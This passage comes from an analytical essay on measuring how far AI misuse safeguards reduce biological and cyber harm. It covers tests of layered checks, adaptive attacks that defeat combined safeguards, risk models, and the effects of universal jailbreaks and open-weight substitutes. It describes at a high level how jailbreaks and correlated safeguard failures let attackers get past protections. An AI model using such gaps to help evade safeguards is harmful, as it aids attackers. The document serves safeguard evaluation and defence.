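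Suppose that every method of getting past the classifier also defeats refusal training. R(post) is then 80 million, the same as with the classifier alone, and the leave-one-out figure for refusal training falls from 20 million to zero. The add-one-in figure is still 80 million, so a developer that tested refusal training only in isolation would not notice the change.

### What tests of combined safeguards have found

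Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether miss rates multiply for checks on AI agents, which are assistants that act through software tools. The checks examine each proposed action before it runs. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 were dangerous enough to block. One check used fixed rules to look for patterns in the text, and four others were language models acting as judges.

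The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, almost five times the expected 1.1%. Using judges from different companies brought no clear advantage.

Yang also found that how well a check performs alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. When referring an action to a human counted as a miss, the rules missed 13.9% of dangerous actions and the judges missed 13.3% on average. But adding the rules to a group of three judges caught an average of 21.5 dangerous actions that all three had missed, while adding a fourth judge caught only 5.5. If a referral counts as a catch, the averages are 7.75 and 5.25, so part of the rules' advantage depends on whether a human is there to handle referrals. An extra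 set of rules for cloud computing reduced the rules' own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

These results support combining different kinds of safeguard, with some reservations. Nobody was adapting attacks to get past the checks. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. The rules missed 53% of actions in a field they were not designed for, and a check that misses that many adds little protection even if it fails independently of the others.

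Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attacks that adapt to each defence. They put seven safeguards around small, older open-weight models and attacked the safeguards both one at a time and together. One safeguard, a separate model that screens requests and answers, blocked almost everything in the main test, so they also tested the other six without it:

| Six safeguards without the screening model | Share of 100 harmful behaviours obtained |
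|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| All six, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| All six, attacked together | 57% |

The prediction of 47% is the share of behaviours that got past every safeguard in the separate tests, so it already accounts for safeguards that fail on the same behaviours. Multiplying the rates would have given about 14% (0.74⁵ × 0.65), because the five weaker safeguards each let through about as much as no safeguard at all (74%). Even 47% was too low, and more than half of the expected improvement over the best single safeguard disappeared when the six ran together. None of the four pairs that the researchers tested did better than its stronger member alone.

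When combined, the seven safeguards also refused more harmless requests than expected from the separate tests, 83% of a set rather than 60%. Some requests failed when all seven were active, even though each safeguard would have allowed them on its own.

Some harmful behaviours were easier than others to get from the underlying model, with or without safeguards, and this accounted for 71% of the association between pairs of the six weaker safeguards. A developer therefore can't assume that safeguards fail independently just because they work differently. But most of the safeguards in this experiment barely hindered the attacks, so the percentages are weak evidence about the classifiers that leading companies use.

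### Testing account bans and patching separately

Clymer and colleagues test most safeguards together, which captures any correlation between them. They leave account bans out of the joint test because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses, and the results would become erratic.

In the main safeguard evaluation, testers therefore receive a time penalty instead. A second red team estimates its size by trying to get new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods that the testers can't use. For example, if a tester needs 40 hours to get a set of answers and would have lost three accounts, each taking 10 hours to replace, the total is 70 hours.

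Although the time added by each safeguard can be summed, the reductions in risk cannot. Under the earlier straight-line assumptions, R(post) is 60 million dollars when evasion takes three times as long as the productive work. If bans raise that to four times as long, R(post) falls to 240/5 = 48 million. If evasion otherwise took no time, the same bans would cut the risk from 240 to 120 million. The dollar value of a ban that adds ten hours therefore depends on how much time the other safeguards already add.

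Clymer and colleagues describe a separate test of vulnerability patching for use when testers rarely find a way past the safeguards. The developer creates several variants of each successful method and gives them to different testers. This provides more cases for estimating how long patching delays an attacker.

Adding separately measured times to the main result can miss several effects:

- A ban may do more than cost time. Someone who fears a report to the police may give up altogether, in which case the estimate of risk is too high.
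- The cost of a ban may fall with practice. An attacker who has found a reliable source of accounts may replace the third one in minutes, in which case a fixed penalty of ten hours makes the estimate too low.
- The test of patching uses variants of known methods, so it gives little information about how patches would affect a new one.
- Bans and patches both depend partly on the classifiers, which flag suspicious users and identify some of the methods that need patching.

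The last effect matters most for dividing the credit. In the main evaluation, a tester who avoids detection receives no time penalty for bans, so the total still reflects the dependence of bans on detection. But an analyst who estimated the classifier's leave-one-out figure by removing only the time the classifier itself adds for an attacker would underestimate it, because many bans and patches would also stop if the classifier failed.

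### Changes in the world

Risk can also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the developer. Suppose the companies that make synthetic DNA begin to screen all orders, and this halves every attacker's chance of success, with or without an assistant:

| Millions of dollars a year | Before screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| R(none) | 30 | 15 |
| R(pre) | 240 | 120 |
| R(post) | 60 | 30 |
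| Safeguard effect | 180 | 90 |
| Residual uplift | 30 | 15 |
| Share of added risk that safeguards remove | 86% | 86% |

The safeguard effect falls by half even though the same safeguards take just as long to evade. They prevent less harm because screening has made the unsafeguarded assistant less dangerous. The share of added risk that they remove stays at 86%, so it is a better measure for comparing safeguards across years. But that share would change if screening did not affect all attackers equally. For example, if the unsafeguarded assistant helped people get around the screening, R(pre) would fall by less than half, and the safeguards would prevent more than 90 million dollars of harm.

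An analyst can represent such a measure in Clymer and colleagues' model by lowering the damage per success or the chances of success, keeping the red team's results unchanged, and recalculating all three risks.

Any comparison should assume the same state of the world in all three scenarios. Suppose a developer estimates R(pre) at $240 million before screening begins and R(post) at $30 million afterwards. Subtracting one from the other would credit its safeguards with removing $210 million, when they remove $180 million without screening and $90 million with it. The error can also understate the safeguards' effect. If there was no screening and the number of attempts doubled between the two estimates, R(post) would be $120 million. The safeguards would then seem to remove only $120 million, when they remove $180 million at the old number of attempts and $360 million at the new one.

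The first section's forecasting survey about epidemics changed the protections at AI companies and DNA screening together. To separate the two, forecasters could have estimated the effect of the companies' protections twice, once with screening in force throughout and once without it.

An analyst who holds the world fixed can still include changes during the year, as long as they occur at the same time and to the same extent in every scenario. For example, if screening will start halfway through the year and attempts are spread evenly, that year's risk is $22.5 million with no assistant, $180 million with an unsafeguarded one and $45 million with a safeguarded one, so the safeguard effect is $135 million.

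## When attackers adapt and safeguards fail

The calculations so far assume that the number of attempts is the same in every scenario, that attackers stay with one assistant, and that its safeguards work equally well all year. Changing any of these assumptions changes the estimates, sometimes by more than the safeguards do.

### More people may try

Suppose the assistant draws in people who would not otherwise have tried, so that there are 20 attempts a year without it, 30 with the unsafeguarded version and 24 with the safeguarded one. The chances of success and the damage per success stay as they were.

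| | No-assistant | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Average success | 1.5% | 12% | 3% |
| Expected harm, millions of dollars a year | 30 | 360 | 72 |

Residual uplift rises from $30 million to $42 million, and the safeguard effect rises from $180 million to $288 million. A developer that assumed attempts would stay at 20 would underestimate both the danger of the release and the value of its safeguards.

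The newcomers may not be as persistent as the people who would have tried anyway. If they all give up after a month, R(pre) is only 280 million and R(post) is 64 million. Safeguards may also affect the two groups differently. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to use such information. Insiders can bypass verification and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each type of actor.

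RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a study of human uplift that AISI commissioned, describes a "significant gap" in what is known about how the growing risk is distributed among attackers, particularly those below expert level.

### Estimating each factor separately

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators published a method for modelling risk in which the number of attempts can change. Murray and colleagues describe the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists this work among a few publications that have become a foundation for modelling AI risks.

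Each model has separate estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The first two are separate because AI can both attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster.

The researchers first set a baseline in which attackers get negligible help from AI. They drew on case studies and statistics from security companies, government agencies and the police, mostly covering the previous two or three years. If attackers were already benefiting from AI in those years, the baseline is too high and the estimated uplift too low. An expert reviewed each baseline model. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues gave one expert twelve probabilities, three of them falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one expert, and the cyber study acknowledges that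 seeing a finished estimate may bias a reviewer towards it.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts to imagine that attackers had full access to a model that could reliably solve a given task and all easier ones, but usually failed at harder ones. The experts then estimated what each risk factor would be.

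Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, in which a criminal group of about ten people attacks a small or medium-sized business with ransomware. Each gave 50 estimates with uncertainty ranges, discussed them with the others and revised them. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimating one scenario this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

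With the best AI systems of late 2025, estimated harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Estimated harm was significantly higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, though attempts per actor never contributed the most. Evidence that AI would lead attackers to larger targets was mixed. The ransomware models showed no clear shift. In the models of attacks on electricity companies, more attackers turned to large companies, but successful attacks on large companies increased less than those on small ones.

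The researchers divide the credit for an increase in risk by applying Shapley values to the logarithm of the risk. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so a factor's share doesn't depend on the order in which the analyst changes the factors. In the example with 30 attempts, R(pre) is 12 times R(none). Success rises by a factor of 8 and attempts by a factor of 1.5, so attempts receive log 1.5 / log 12, or 16% of the credit. The order would matter if the credit were divided in dollars, because ten extra attempts add $15 million at the old success rate and $120 million at the new one.

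### How uncertain the estimates are

The cyber study's estimates were least certain for quantities such as the number of actors and the damage, which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed across the three scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities of success differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the factors, the increase in total harm estimated by the human experts was in some cases more than ten times that estimated by the simulated experts. The human experts also disagreed with one another about quantities, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

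In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimates implied that AI would reduce harm. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall probably comes from how the researchers turned ranges into averages. For quantities, they used a distribution with the mean

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

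If a baseline estimate has a most likely value of 1 and a range of 0–20, its mean is 4. Narrowing the range to 0–2 while keeping the most likely value at 1 lowers the mean to 1. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so estimated harm could fall even when they predicted no real change.

A reader of SaferAI's summary questioned the whole approach and suggested that experts would give better estimates if asked directly about total damage. The reader also warned that the number of attacks could rise very unevenly. One possible reason is profit. If an attack costs a criminal $10,000 and pays $200,000 when it succeeds, the criminal breaks even at a 5% success rate. Safeguards that reduce the chance of success from 6% to 4% make the attack unprofitable, so they could stop most attempts even though they cut each attempt's chance by only a third.

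SaferAI replies to such doubts that explicit estimates let experts see exactly where they disagree. It has not yet compared its models with real incident data, and the models do not account for defences changing as AI improves. SaferAI's researchers advise against using the numbers for decisions without further validation.

The cyber study leaves out safeguards and assumes that attackers already have full access to the AI's capabilities. It therefore compares a world without AI to something close to the pre-mitigation scenario, and does not estimate R(post). The researchers propose adding the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access, which they left out because they believed that determined attackers could usually get such access at the time. A single probability would still be a rough substitute for a red team's results, since an attacker's access depends on how long they keep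 trying.

### When attackers can switch models

Safeguards on one assistant no longer reduce risk once attackers can switch to an equally capable model that has no safeguards. Earlier sections treated such a model as part of the baseline from the start. If it instead appears during the year, the safeguards reduce risk until then.

Open-weight models are the most likely substitutes, because users can run them without the developer's safeguards. Users can also build them into automated tools, which is one reason Anterola and colleagues allow a higher exposure factor for published weights than for a public interface. An open-weight model with the same abilities as the assistant could therefore cause more harm than the unsafeguarded assistant offered only through an interface.

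In July 2026, AISI put the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months for two models on cyber tasks. The table below applies these lags to the original example, with 20 attempts in every scenario. It assumes all attackers switch as soon as an equal model appears, and risk immediately rises to $240 million a year. The figures cover the first year after release, in millions of dollars.

| Equal open-weight model appears | R(none) | R(pre) | R(post) | Safeguard effect | Residual uplift |
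|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After more than a year | 30 | 240 | 60 | 180 | 30 |
| After 7 months | 117.5 | 240 | 135 | 105 | 17.5 |
| After 4 months | 170 | 240 | 180 | 60 | 10 |

If an unguarded open-weight model arrives sooner, the safeguards prevent less harm and the developer's release adds less, but total harm rises. The safeguards still give hospitals and software companies time to prepare for attackers who have an unguarded model. A developer that skipped the safeguards because an open-weight model was four months away would add $60 million of expected harm in those four months.

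AISI's estimate leaves much of the calculation uncertain. Results on cyber tasks are weak evidence about biology, where developers may have filtered the training data of open-weight models. A lag in test results also differs from a lag in use, because attackers need time and effort to switch. If half the attackers never switched, a four-month lag would leave a safeguard effect of $120 million instead of $60 million. Two models are also too few to predict how long the next lag will be.

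### When safeguards fail

Safeguards can also lose their effect while attackers stay with the same assistant. If there is a 10% chance that they are fully open for the whole year, expected harm is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 240 = 78 million dollars

Residual uplift rises from 30 million to 48 million, and the safeguard effect falls from 180 million to 162 million. If the limit on residual uplift is 50 million, the developer could accept at most an 11% chance of the safeguards failing. The average is a poor guide to either outcome, because expected harm is 60 million in a year when the safeguards hold and 240 million in a year when they fail.

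Gradual weakening of the safeguards has a similar effect. At release, evasion in the example takes three times as long as productive work. If people share better methods and this ratio falls steadily over the year from three to one, R(post) rises from $60 million to $120 million a year and averages about $83 million.

Both calculations assume that risk changes as soon as the safeguards do. Clymer and colleagues allow for a delay, because an attacker who gains full access still needs time to use it. They simulate a deployment in which novices begin attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen date. From then on, everyone progresses as fast as they would with the unsafeguarded assistant. Someone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues from the equivalent point on the unsafeguarded curve. The researchers run the simulation many times and record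 how often attempts succeed before and after the jailbreak.

In Clymer and colleagues' example, risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer promises to correct the problem within one month of detecting it, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant. They conclude that one month is short enough.

The invented example shows where the delay comes from. An attacker's chance of success grows by 1 percentage point a month with working safeguards and by 4 points a month without them. Someone who has worked for three months when the jailbreak appears has a 3% chance. After two more months with full access, the chance is 11%, compared with 5% if the safeguards had held. The table shows how the risk from attempts ending at each date changes, expressed in millions of dollars a year:

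| Months after the jailbreak | Never fixed | Fixed after one month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 180 | 90 |
| 5 | 240 | 90 |
| 6 | 240 | 60 |

If the threshold for R(post) is $150 million a year, the developer has two months before risk reaches it. If the threshold is $80 million, risk reaches it in ten days, so a one-month response is too slow. The three months in the safety case therefore depend on the chosen threshold and on how long attempts last.

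Risk also doesn't return to its original level as soon as the problem is fixed. In the table, it stays higher until the sixth month because people who benefited from the jailbreak are still working on their attempts. The month of failure adds $15 million of expected harm in total, most of it after the repair.

The developer's month begins only when it detects the jailbreak, but attackers benefit as soon as they have it. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before the developer finds it, and the fix takes a further month, attackers can use it for more than three months. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore keeps its red team working after release and watches social media and black markets for new jailbreaks.

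The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. A widely reported jailbreak could attract people who had been waiting for one. If attempts rose to 30 a year, risk in the example would eventually reach 360 million dollars a year instead of 240 million.

### Harms that need little time or few answers

A slow response to a safeguard failure is safe only if the harm takes a long time to carry out. If an attack takes three days, nearly all the attempts that end during the month of failure benefit fully from the jailbreak. Risk reaches its new level within three days, almost four weeks before the developer restores the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too long in such cases, which they leave as an open question.

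If an attack needs only a few answers from the assistant, the safeguards have to prevent the first breach, even if the rest of the work takes months. An attacker who needs five answers can get them in one afternoon and keep them after the developer repairs the safeguards or withdraws the assistant. Daily patching does little to stop this attacker, but it forces someone who needs new answers every week to find another way in after each patch.

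### What recorded misuse can show

Developers publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. If the models were released with safeguards, these cases belong to the post-mitigation scenario and can show what attackers ask for, which methods they use and where the safeguards failed. For example, the SaferAI cyber study cites Anthropic's 2025 report on an espionage campaign carried out with AI as evidence that leading models could still be jailbroken.

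The number of reported cases is at best a lower limit on misuse. Suppose a developer finds 12 attempts in a year. If it detects half of all attempts, there were 24, but if it detects a quarter, there were 48. A rise in reported cases can mean more misuse or better detection.

A developer could roughly estimate how many misuse attempts it misses by comparing its own detections with cases found independently. If its classifiers find 12 attempts, police investigations find 8, and 4 appear in both sets, the classifiers have found half of the police's cases. That suggests 12 / 0.5 = 24 attempts in all. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to catch the same careless attackers and miss the same skilled ones.

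Even a complete list of attempts would not show how much harm they caused in total. Victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations, and attackers rarely publish their failures. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for reliable quantitative analysis, and warn that old incidents may be a poor guide to new models. There are more records of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Rodriguez and co-authors that used more than 12,000 incidents to identify the steps where AI could save attackers the most effort.

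When disasters are rare, a long period without a successful attack can at least set an upper limit on their rate. Ten years with no successful attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, a constant rate above about 0.3 a year. This is the rate in the example's no-assistant scenario, so even a decade without a success could barely exclude it. A single year without an attack succeeding is much weaker evidence, since it has a 74% chance of happening without the assistant and a 55% chance with the safeguarded one.

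These records can't supply the two counterfactual figures, R(none) and R(pre). When a developer bans someone, it doesn't learn whether that person would have succeeded with an unsafeguarded assistant, or would have tried at all with no assistant. People who never asked because they expected a refusal leave no record, although they might have used an unsafeguarded assistant. An attacker who gets past the safeguards shows what one person can achieve with nearly full access, but not how many others would have tried if access had been open to everyone.

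Records from before the release are closer to the no-assistant scenario, but other conditions may have changed since then. If harm rises from $30 million to $60 million after a release, the assistant may have caused anywhere from none to all of the increase.
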